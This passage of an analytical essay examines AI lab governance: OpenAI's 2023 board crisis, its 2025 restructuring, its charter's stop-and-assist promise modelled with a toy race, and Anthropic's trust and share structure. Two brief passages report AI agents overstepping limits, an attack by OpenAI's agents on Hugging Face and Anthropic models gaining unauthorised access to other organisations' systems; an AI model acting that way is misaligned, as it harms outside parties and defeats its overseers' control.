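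On paper, this was a strong answer to whom an AGI would serve. But the nonprofit was small. It reported spending $51 million in 2018 and only $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, invested its first $1 billion in 2019 and was also its exclusive cloud provider, so the company under the board's authority could not train its models without Microsoft's computers.

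### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Legally, they needed no one's permission. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and the investors had accepted in writing that pursuing the mission might reduce their returns.

The board reversed its decision after five days. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group, and said their colleagues could join them. About 90% of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to follow unless the board resigned. Altman returned as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chair.

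OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in 2025 that the employees' support for Altman was not about money and that there was no evidence it was. A former employee who had signed the letter told Obsolete that this was "a blatant lie". Employees were about to sell some of their shares to investors, and many had millions of dollars at stake. The former employee also said that many colleagues did not trust Altman even then, but thought the company would collapse if they did not sign. This is one anonymous person's account, but employees could have had both motives, since a collapse would have destroyed both their work and the value of their shares.

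The directors still had the legal right to keep Altman out, and neither Microsoft nor the staff outvoted them or took them to court. But the directors might have been left in charge of a company with hardly any employees. The threat that staff would leave for Microsoft was credible because Microsoft had money, computers and a licence to OpenAI's existing models. Competition thus directly weakened the nonprofit's control, because a board that removes a popular chief executive needs the staff to stay, and keeping them is much harder when a rival can hire nearly all of them within days.

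The outcome may have been avoidable. The directors gave the staff very little explanation and acted while a share sale was under way. They might have kept more employees on their side if they had explained their reasons. But after 2023, OpenAI's directors had good reason to think they could lose the company if they used their main power, which was to fire the chief executive.

### The recapitalisation of October 2025

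Investors were reportedly uneasy about nonprofit control after Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's lawyers later told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined because of the company's structure. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, committed $30 billion but could take back $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would have kept some shares and paid for charitable work in fields such as health and education.

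The plan had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit with headquarters and charitable assets in California. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". In May 2025, after discussions with both offices and much public opposition, OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. On 28 October it completed a revised restructuring, in which the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation.

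The table is based mainly on Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which compares the three arrangements.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can remove them; can halt releases |
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
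| Cap on investors' returns | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19%, according to press reports | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from its powers over safety and directors |

When the deal closed, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

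The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, so it does not depend on its 26% stake. The Foundation could sell ordinary shares to pay for grants and still choose the company's whole board. Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation's ordinary shares count in that vote, removing a director it wanted to keep would require about 90% of all other shares at October 2025 stakes, which would be impossible without Microsoft. Removal becomes easier as OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's stake shrinks, though the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

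The most important conditions are in the California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than the usual duty in a public benefit corporation. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a member of the board.

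The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff free of charge, and the Foundation decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Senior managers meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI must give at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent.

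These conditions leave two large gaps. First, notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto. Second, the Foundation's board is free to give up its special shares, which would end the Foundation's rights to appoint directors and to block changes to the company's charter.

The strict duty also covers only safety and security. Decisions about who may use an AGI, at what price and for whose benefit would often be commercial, and in those the directors must consider shareholders' returns. According to Obsolete, no court has ever held a Delaware public benefit corporation liable for neglecting its mission. The Foundation could still replace directors who served the mission badly, but the 2019 structure put the mission above profit in every decision.

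### Who would receive an AGI-sized profit

Suppose that OpenAI has $5 trillion to pay out, the same sum as in the Windfall Clause example, and that the old caps on payouts to investors and employees totaled $1 trillion. OpenAI has never published the real total. Under the 2019 structure, investors and employees would have received $1 trillion and the nonprofit $4 trillion. Under the new structure, which has no cap, the Foundation's 26% stake would give it $1.3 trillion, and the other owners would receive $3.7 trillion. At this level of profit, the restructuring would move $2.7 trillion from a charity to private owners.

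The new arrangement is better for the charity if OpenAI has a smaller success. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the Foundation would now receive $130 billion, whereas under the caps the nonprofit would have received only its stake of about 2%, or $10 billion. Ignoring that stake, the charity would receive the same amount under both structures if the payout were about $1.35 trillion. The Foundation therefore gave up most of its claim on an enormous profit in exchange for a much larger share of a smaller one. That trade could be sensible for most charities, but it is odd for one whose purpose is to see that AGI benefits everyone, because the claim it gave up was the one that mattered if OpenAI succeeded.

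The warrant might make up some of the difference. It gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. In the $5 trillion example, the Foundation would need 80% of the company to match its old claim. OpenAI has said that the warrant could bring "significant additional equity" but has not published enough to show how much. *Not for Private Gain* also warns that a bonus for a rising share price could lead the Foundation to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

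Removing the cap may also make the race more dangerous, because OpenAI's investors now gain more from winning than they did before.

By the end of 2025, the Foundation's holding had grown to about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports, based on a tax filing that The New York Times obtained, that the Foundation had become the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

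The OpenAI Foundation's grants for 2025 came to about $41 million, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Foundation had held its new stake for only two months. Nearly all of the money, $40.5 million, went to 208 nonprofits through a programme for community organisations, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In March 2026 the Foundation promised to give at least $1 billion within a year. By early December it had approved that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars, 凤凰网 reports. It has also committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society from risks of AI, without giving a timetable.

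These grants are far larger than the $7.6 million the nonprofit gave in 2024. But a charity's board may spend the public's share of OpenAI as it thinks best, within the charity's mission. Members of the public have no right to any particular part of that share and no vote on how the board uses it.

### Microsoft and the declaration of AGI

The restructuring also changed what rights Microsoft would have once OpenAI reached AGI. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) announced on the same day, its licence ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI. If the independent expert panel had confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods, which would have ended by 2030 in any case. But it would have kept its licence to the AGI itself, which the 2019 terms excluded.

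In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would no longer depend on its technical progress. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive (OpenAI, 2026). The payments continue through 2030, up to a total limit, and OpenAI's revenue share is 20%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). OpenAI was also winding down the transfer of its research methods. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper. Microsoft no longer had to fear that OpenAI would declare AGI and cut it off.

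OpenAI became free to sell through other cloud companies. Its plan to offer products on Amazon's cloud had set off the negotiations, according to a report by The Information cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. In July, Malik's *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (2026) reported that the companies had revised their partnership again, but the change it describes is the end of Microsoft's exclusive rights, which they had announced in April.

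OpenAI did not mention the expert panel in April, and the panel's verdict would no longer decide any of Microsoft's commercial rights. OpenAI's board would still have to judge how close AGI was, for example to apply the charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project. The new terms remove an obvious motive for OpenAI to declare AGI too early and for Microsoft to deny it. They also remove the last arrangement under which an investor would have lost anything if AGI were reached.

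### Whether the nonprofit is really in charge

The main criticism of the new structure is that the Foundation and the company it supervises have almost the same directors. When *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an assessment by campaigners, appeared a year after the restructuring, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. The nine included David Vélez and Robin Vince, finance executives who had joined in July. The two who sat only on the Foundation's board were Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second independent member.

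These nine people must put the mission first as directors of the Foundation, but as directors of the company they must weigh it against shareholders' returns, except on safety and security issues. If they become loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors provides little protection, because they would have to replace themselves. California requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, which seems a weak remedy. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance".

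Some directors may also have a personal financial interest in OpenAI's deals. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, evidence from Musk's lawsuit showed that Altman had stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. One was the chip maker Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring. Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, also owned part of Cerebras. These shared investments make it harder to treat the board as a neutral check on its chief executive, though they do not prove that OpenAI overpaid.

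The campaigners also criticise OpenAI for closing four safety teams in about two years and for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement. The second charge is less serious than it sounds, because the California agreement preserves the mission in the company's founding certificate, which is separate from the mission statement, and adds a safety duty that directors did not have in this form before. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, is a better test of the new safeguards. California's attorney general is investigating the attack. OpenAI's controls failed, but that alone does not show that directors put profit ahead of safety.

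Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, defends the deal by arguing that safety now has "primacy" and that both states can hold OpenAI to its commitments. Taylor, who chairs both boards, emphasises money in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), writing that the nonprofit stays in control and gains "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Even Not for Private Gain, which still considers the outcome contrary to OpenAI's mission, calls it a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal. It adds that the states may supervise OpenAI more closely than before, because they now hold regular meetings and have specific promises to enforce.

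The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen calls the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is arguably a counterexample, but hardly a reassuring one. The conditions of 2025 give the Foundation a narrower power that should be easier to use, since delaying a model is a smaller step than dismissing a chief executive and gives employees less reason to leave. A delay could still cost the company billions of dollars and let competitors get ahead. The Foundation therefore has legal control, but its control in practice depends on whether a few directors would use their authority against a company that most of them also run.

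### Musk's lawsuit and the share listing

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, claiming that they had broken a promise to keep the laboratory a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. He later asked the court to award $150 billion to a charitable trust and to undo the for-profit structure. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

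Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the time limit expired was a question of fact. The ruling leaves the new structure in place without settling whether a charity may lawfully make such a change. The two attorneys general remain, for now, the main legal check on OpenAI's mission.

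The verdict removed one obstacle to OpenAI selling shares to the public. The company was still preparing to list in late October 2026, when the campaigners published their report card. Republican attorneys general from ten states had asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into Altman's business dealings before the listing.

A listing would not by itself let new shareholders elect directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create shares that elect directors, with an exception for some shares issued in acquisitions. But new shares would reduce the Foundation's part of any payout and make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors.

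A listing could also help the mission by making it easier for shareholders to hold directors to it. Delaware law lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to weigh its public purpose, but in a private company they must hold at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in the spring of 2026, that was about $17 billion worth. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, so a small foundation or a wealthy former employee could bring a case.

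## OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project

In April 2018, before it had any shareholders, OpenAI made the promise that could cost its future shareholders the most money. Its charter warned that developers close to AGI might end up racing with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Campaigners call this the stop-and-assist clause. It would remove a competitor from the race, whereas a windfall clause makes losing the race less bad.

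### What the clause requires

OpenAI's charter does not define "value-aligned", but the rest of the document suggests that the values are that AGI should benefit everyone and that nobody should use it to harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It is unclear whether a project qualifies by professing these values or must be legally bound to uphold them. If professing them is enough, almost every leading developer qualifies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes public commitments to responsible AI from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

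"Safety-conscious" is a low bar too. The other project has to care about safety, but it doesn't have to be safer than OpenAI.

OpenAI says a typical condition for the promise to take effect might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If "success" means AGI that works as intended, the promise could fail to apply in the most dangerous races. In the race model's first example, the leader has only a 20% chance of safe success, so on that reading OpenAI could keep competing with it.

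The charter does not say who decides whether a rival has come close enough to building AGI to trigger the promise, and the 2025 restructuring did not clearly settle the question. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to publish the charter. Presumably the company's own directors would be the first to decide whether a rival qualified.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee might also have a view. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance. But helping a competitor is a much bigger step than delaying a model. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the Foundation has dedicated staff to oversee the company, and part-time directors would struggle to estimate a rival's chances without them.

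An attorney in the Delaware attorney general's office called the charter "one of the key concessions" the state had won from OpenAI. But *Not for Private Gain* points out that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not.

OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements". These would have to settle whether OpenAI hands over its models, computers and researchers, whether it keeps selling ChatGPT, and what its investors receive. The other project might refuse the help. The charter gives OpenAI no say in how the project it assists would use an AGI, so OpenAI could keep its promise and leave all control over the AGI to the other developer's owners.

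### The effect of one withdrawal

Suppose developer A has a capability of 1.0, B has 0.9 and C has 0.6, and each has an enmity of 0.5. In the race model, the leader's safety is its lead over the nearest rival divided by that rival's enmity.

| Situation | A's lead | Nearest rival's enmity | A's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three compete | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| B joins A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
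| B joins A, and C's enmity is 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| C joins A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

When B joins A, A's safety quadruples even if B's researchers add nothing to A's capability. B's expected payoff also rises from 0.1 to 0.4, even if A gives it none of the profits. The initial payoff is 0.1 because A succeeds with probability 0.2 while B competes, and B values that success at 0.5. In the model, a runner-up that knows it will lose therefore has a selfish reason to keep a promise like OpenAI's.

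The promise only works if the nearest rival makes it. If C withdraws, B is still close behind and A is no safer. A fourth developer with a capability of 0.9 would cancel the benefit of B's withdrawal. This is a serious weakness because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have leading models.

These figures leave out several things. B's people and computers might raise A's capability to 1.1, and A could then be completely safe against a rival with an enmity of 0.5. On the other hand, in the model A uses its whole extra lead for precautions, while a real company might use some of it for products. Everyone in the model also knows who is ahead, whereas OpenAI would have to admit that it was behind. Finally, the model counts a merger that leaves fewer people in control of AGI as a pure gain if it makes an accident less likely, although OpenAI's charter treats undue concentration of power as a harm.

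### Which rivals could qualify

Anthropic is the easiest case because its stated purpose is close to OpenAI's. Anthropic (2026) says it is chartered to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust with no financial stake in the company appoints most of its directors.

It is less clear whether a profit-maximising firm such as Google's parent, Alphabet, would count as value-aligned. It could be safety-conscious, but it has no duty above shareholders' returns, and OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. A strict test would also be awkward for OpenAI, whose own mission now takes priority only on safety and security matters. Because "value-aligned" is undefined, OpenAI's board could decide either way depending on whether it wanted to help Google, and nobody could show that the decision was wrong.

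The charter does not exclude foreign projects, so a careful Chinese state laboratory could in principle qualify. But a government that can direct how an AGI is used would be hard to reconcile with the charter's aim of avoiding concentrated power, and the American government could forbid OpenAI to help. Altman wrote in September 2026 that no single country or lab should gain outsized power, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. A state developer is therefore more likely to be C in the example, outside the merger and perhaps with an enmity close to 1.

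An international project might be easier to accept. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggests that major governments could set up a project for many existing developers to join.

### Competition law, investors and staff

A company may decide on its own to stop competing, but an agreement between competitors to do so raises antitrust problems. OpenAI's charter provides for such agreements. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) explains that American courts condemn agreements that directly restrict output or divide up a market, without weighing their benefits. It cites a Supreme Court case about a society of engineers whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, and OpenAI would be making much the same argument about unsafe AI. The court rejected the engineers' argument, reasoning that Congress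 had made a "basic policy" decision to protect competition.

If OpenAI merged with the other developer instead, regulators would ask whether the merger might substantially lessen competition. They would have an obvious reason to challenge a merger between two of the strongest AI companies.

Smaller kinds of help carry less legal risk. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, which Felstead cites as an example of collaboration between competitors. He also lists shared computing power for safety work and agreed pauses, but warns that even unfounded fears of an antitrust case may deter companies from collaborating. In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption to start giving the public confidence in its safety, but he was discussing measures such as independent auditors, which are much smaller steps than leaving the market.

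Investors would have strong reasons to resist a withdrawal, and they have used their money to change OpenAI before. The $6.6 billion they provided in late 2024 would have become debt if OpenAI had not converted to a more ordinary company, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. If directors treated a withdrawal as a safety decision, the California agreement would forbid them from considering these investors' losses. But OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision, so shareholders could dispute whether a withdrawal qualified. The Foundation would also have to give written approval for any sale of the company's material assets.

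Employees could leave, as nearly all of them threatened to do in 2023. Many hold shares whose value depends on OpenAI continuing to compete, and the charter could not make them work for A. If enough of them joined C to raise its capability from 0.6 to 0.8, A's safety would reach only 0.4. If C also had an enmity of 1, A's safety would stay at 0.2 despite B's withdrawal.

### Whether OpenAI has already met its own condition

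daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises a 2026 blog post which argues that the promise already applies. Altman's predictions now put AGI about two years away, and OpenAI's leading models rank below those of Anthropic and Google. On this view, OpenAI meets its own condition and should stop competing.

The premise about timing treats the chance that any developer builds AGI soon as if it were the chance that one particular developer does. If there is a 60% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and three developers are equally likely to do it, each has only a 20% chance. OpenAI's public statements about timing are also much weaker than the charter's condition of a better-than-even chance. In 2023 it wrote that it was "conceivable" that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years.

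The rankings are weak evidence too, because they compare released models on current tasks and the order can change with the next release. They also exclude unreleased models, and Axios reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger ones. And if OpenAI's president was right that GPT-6 Astra started the AGI era, no rival had reached it before OpenAI.

The argument also needs Anthropic or Google to be value-aligned and safety-conscious. Anthropic has a reasonable claim to be both, although Not For Private Gain notes that its models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI has not treated Anthropic as a project to assist. Desmarais reports in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that when Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted military access to its AI in February 2026, OpenAI signed its own deal with the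 Department of War.

The blog post therefore does not establish that a rival has met the condition. But to rebut the post properly, OpenAI would have to publish its own estimate of each rival's chances. In September 2026 the campaigners asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to describe how it was preparing to keep it.

### The principles of April 2026

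*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, sets out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not include the stop-and-assist clause. In the closest passage, Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work".

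Altman's new sentence is weaker than the charter in the most important ways. He expects to collaborate, whereas the charter committed OpenAI to stop competing, and he gives no condition like the charter's two-year example. OpenAI would also continue its own work afterwards. His sentence is broader in one respect, because the other developer does not have to be ahead of OpenAI or share its values.

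Desmarais concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer project, and OpenAI's later statements fit this reading. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* praised competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. In a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, OpenAI rejected "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner". That statement is hard to reconcile with the charter's promise, under which OpenAI would help one project finish first.

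The other reading is that Altman restated OpenAI's general outlook and left the charter in force. In the same post, he promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, and he did not announce that the clause had ended. OpenAI still had the full charter on its website on 16 August 2026, nearly four months later. Its agreement with California also requires the company to publish the charter. However, the agreement does not list amending the charter among the changes that need the Foundation's approval or those that require notice to the attorney general. So OpenAI might try to publish a weaker version, though California could object that it had agreed to the text of October 2025.

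According to the documents, the second reading is correct, because OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise. The first reading is a better guide to what OpenAI would do, because it has recently proposed that every developer accept limits while continuing to compete. In its November post, OpenAI called for shared safety standards so that more careful companies would not fall behind.

In the three-developer example, a standard that required a safety level of 0.8 would protect the public as well as B's withdrawal would, and B could stay in business. But B would have a strong reason to cheat, because cutting its safety to just below 0.7 would let it overtake A and raise its expected payoff from 0.4 to about 0.7. Shared standards would therefore need an enforcer with power over every serious competitor.

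## Anthropic: a trust that appoints directors

In November 2023, the month OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Dario Amodei turned down a proposal to merge Anthropic with OpenAI, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). The merger would have removed one of OpenAI's strongest rivals. Amodei and six colleagues had left OpenAI in 2020 over disagreements about AI safety and founded Anthropic early the next year.

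### Why cautious researchers joined the race

Anthropic fears a race to build powerful AI but has joined it, arguing that other companies will build such AI whether or not it takes part. Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need such models to work on. A developer near the front can also show rivals that precautions are affordable, and governments are more likely to listen to it. Training these models costs billions of dollars, so the developer also has to sell products and attract investors.

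The objection is that each new developer is also a new competitor, so its entry has the opposite effect to a withdrawal like the one OpenAI promised. In the earlier three-developer example, the chance of disaster fell from 80% to 20% when B, the runner-up, left the race. A newcomer in B's position would raise it to 80% again. A newcomer that overtook the leader would need a capability of 1.4, against the leader's 1.0, to keep the chance at 20%.

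A newcomer that hardly minded losing would not put this pressure on the leader. Anthropic's founders might say they are such a newcomer, but that would remove the pressure only if the leader believed them.

Any benefit from Anthropic's entry must therefore come from things the model leaves out, such as safety research and influence on other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's first one, which is some evidence of influence. But Anthropic may also be speeding up the race. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning to investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

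### How the Trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect and remove some of the company's directors. This power comes from Class T, a special class of shares that Anthropic created in 2023 and that only the Trust can hold. The shares pay nothing and carry no vote on ordinary shareholder business.

The trustees could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The board has since grown to seven directors, and the Trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

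The trustees choose their own successors. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), they vote by majority after notifying the board's nominating committee, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Anthropic says the trustees consult the company about new members. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the Trust and that Stubbs joined in October 2026. One of the five places was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

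This arrangement protects the trustees from investors, who cannot replace them. It also means nobody outside the Trust can remove trustees who become passive or too close to the company. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

The trustees do not run the company. They cannot dismiss Amodei as chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), but they can replace directors until the board is willing to dismiss him.

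### Who sits on the board

loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer, lists the directors on 7 October 2026. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had appointed three directors: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. The Trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

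The vacancy left the board with three directors appointed by the Trust and three others. Dario Amodei could break a tie under the charter then in force, so the Trust's appointees could not outvote the others. The trustees had the right to appoint a majority but had gone at least four months without using it.

Even when all seven board seats are full, the Trust's majority depends on a director whom the trustees cannot choose alone. They can fill three seats on their own and nominate the director for a fourth, but that director cannot join or leave the board without the consent of its nominating committee, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Daniela Amodei is on that committee, and Head Topics expects the founders to control it. If they do, the trustees and founders can each choose three directors, and the seventh must be acceptable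 to both.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as OpenAI now is, but its directors' legal duty is weaker in one important respect. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* points out that Anthropic's directors may weigh shareholders' returns even on safety and security questions, where OpenAI's directors must ignore them. Because Anthropic was never a charity, no attorney general supervises its mission the way those of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's.

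### Who can overrule the trustees

Under the Trust's original terms, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Fortune (2026) calls this a "kill switch" in its account of a paper that still rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's.

Outsiders have found it hard to tell how easily shareholders could use this power. According to loops, the company's charter before the listing contained no way to override the Trust, and the trustees had to agree before anyone could convert their special share into an ordinary one. The override mechanism therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. loops also found references to a private voting agreement that might limit whom the trustees can appoint.

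Since Anthropic listed its shares, its founders and staff have been the people best placed to overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule it if the employees agree. This is probably safer than leaving the power with outside investors, because many employees joined Anthropic for its mission. But they also own shares, and they may side with the founders in a dispute. They could help to overrule the trustees by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign in 2023 to reverse their board's decision.

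### Investors with money and no votes

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. Seven companies, most of them suppliers of chips or computing power, bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales.

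The company now has five classes of shares, which separate votes from profits almost completely.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
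| T | The Trust | Elects four of seven directors, one of them subject to consent | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, not counting a slight dilution from extra shares sold in the offering. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion excluding employees' options, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amazon's stake was therefore worth roughly $160 billion and Google's almost $150 billion. Neither company can use its shares to elect a director, and nor can the buyers in the private sale, who include Google, Microsoft and the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that Nvidia alone was due to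 invest $10 billion.

These investors can still put pressure on Anthropic through its contracts. The company has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all on computing power, and about $70.7 billion is due within twelve months of September 2026. Suppliers' contracts specify when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner adds that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to influence the company. But if the board decided to stop selling Anthropic's best model for a year, the company would still owe the rent. It could survive such a decision for some time on the new money and the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments it had at the end of September.

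The Trust kept its right to elect directors after the listing. The listing also gave the founders extra voting power for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. They can now decide who fills all three seats that the Trust doesn't control, including the one that belonged to preferred investors. The votes of their special share adjust to stay at 50.1%, so issuing more shares does not dilute their power.

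Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the special share, and a majority normally decides. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the share starts to lapse, and the company takes it back without payment 450 days later, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The other shareholders would then elect directors to the three seats, and the Trust would keep its own rights. Directors would also begin to serve staggered three-year terms, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes as a traditional defence against hostile takeovers.

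Anthropic is well protected from shareholders who want more profit, but less well protected from its founders. The arrangement depends on the founders' judgement for as long as at least three of them stay. This may reassure outsiders who trust the founders, but others have to hope that the trustees would confront them, which the trustees have not yet done in public.

### A promise to pause that depends on rivals

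Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of whether such a company keeps promises that work against its interests. The first version, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous ability in AI models and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind, with no exception for a close race with competitors.

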